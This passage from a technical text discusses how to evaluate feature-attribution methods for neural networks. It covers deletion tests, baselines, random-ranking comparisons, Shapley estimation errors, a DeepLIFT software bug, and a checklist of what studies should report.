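Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard and make no claim about how often these failures occur in trained networks. All three benchmarks are better at exposing a method's faults than at showing that it is reliable, because a failure on a planted answer proves that the method can fail in that way, but a success on a small, orderly network is weak evidence about a large one trained on ordinary data.

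### Verdicts that survive

Some conclusions about attribution methods don't require a universally correct removal operation. For example, a method has a problem if it scores worse than a random ranking on a test that removes features the same way the method does. If occlusion with black patches does worse than chance on black deletion over many images, a mismatched fill can't explain the result, and the ranking is a poor guide to what happens as black patches accumulate.

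An attribution method can do badly on a deletion test even when its individual scores are correct. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 if feature 1, feature 2 or both are present, and adds 0.1 if feature 3 is present. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, correctly reports falls of 0, 0 and 0.1, so it ranks feature 3 first. Deleting feature 3 and then the other two gives outputs of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which average 0.70. Random orders average 0.65, which is a better score because the test rewards outputs that fall quickly. To show that a method has miscalculated, a test must remove the same number of features at once as the method does and use the same fill.

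Beating a random ranking is much weaker evidence. Any map that marks compact regions can easily outscore scattered random pixels, and sometimes even an edge detector can, without using the network. The comparison can also reveal a bad metric. When Rawal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on the OpenXAI benchmark, random explanations ranked surprisingly well on both prediction-gap metrics.

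The result is stronger if one method wins under every reasonable removal operation. A simple case is the linear model with a uniform baseline between −1 and 2/3, where the ranking 2, 1, 3 wins throughout the range. The tester can then say that the choice among those operations didn't decide the winner. To make this convincing, the tester should choose the operations before seeing the scores and give reasons for leaving others out.

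This result applies only to the networks, data and attribution methods tested. The winning method may still give wrong attributions for many predictions, and an untested method might score higher. The removal operations may also have something in common that favors the winning method, such as hiding the same image segments that it hides.

A faithfulness score shows most clearly how closely a method approximates the values it is meant to estimate. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so they should agree given the same baseline and enough samples. On the logical AND network, KernelSHAP's error was 0.355 and Shapley value sampling's was 0.010. Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP does badly on such networks because it fits a linear model. But with the proper weights and enough samples, that linear model gives exact Shapley values however nonlinear the network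 is, so too few samples is a more likely cause.

XAI-Units also exposed a software error. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network where the other methods had none. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalization step to the wrong kind of output. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Such a test can show that a program doesn't compute what it is supposed to, but it can't show that the quantity is worth computing, since even correctly calculated Shapley values may be the wrong basis for a loan notice.

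### Different targets and bad calculations

Two different attributions can both be correct if they use different baselines. In the linear model, a zero baseline gives $(4, 6, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 2.5, -3)$ gives $(4, 1, 5)$. But a program that is supposed to use a zero baseline and returns $(4, 1, 5)$ has a fault, regardless of which baseline is the better choice.

Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for such cases. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, since pixel scores aren't directly comparable with segment scores. They then compare the methods' baselines and rules for absent features, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

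A disagreement between methods can tell us something about the model even when the methods don't share these choices. Sarpong and Commey's broader principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share them, goes too far. In their own example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is about 0.034 and integrated gradients from zero gives about 0.993. The two methods measure different things, so their disagreement is no reason to reject either, but the gap between them shows that the output has levelled off.

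### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist asks studies that use attributions to report ten items:

1. The model, the input and the exact output explained, such as a logit or a probability.
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing, grouping or rescaling of the scores.
3. The baseline, or the data from which baselines are drawn.
4. The rule for absent features, or the distribution of perturbations.
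5. The path or sampling scheme, including the number of steps or samples.
6. The mathematical properties that the method does and doesn't satisfy.
7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty.
8. The result of a sanity check that randomizes the model's weights or the training labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, meaning how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.
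10. Known failures that could affect the study.

The list covers the attribution method's removal operation thoroughly but doesn't explicitly include the metric's. Its two illustrative reports show why this matters. One explains a credit model by replacing an applicant's values with those of other people, then gives an infidelity of 0.012 under slight Gaussian noise. That number measures how well the scores predict the effect of small changes, not the effect of replacing someone's income with another person's.

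The other report uses integrated gradients with a heavily blurred baseline and gives an insertion score of 0.74, but doesn't specify the starting image for the insertion test. The method and the metric share a removal operation if the test starts from a blurred image, as the original RISE test does, but not if it starts from black. Readers need to know which image was used before comparing 0.74 with another method's score.

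A study that reports a faithfulness score should therefore state what the metric puts in place of removed features, how many it removes at a time and in which order, and which of the compared methods use the same removal operation. It should also report the score of a random ranking under the same conditions. If the attributions are compact, the random ranking should be made of compact regions too.
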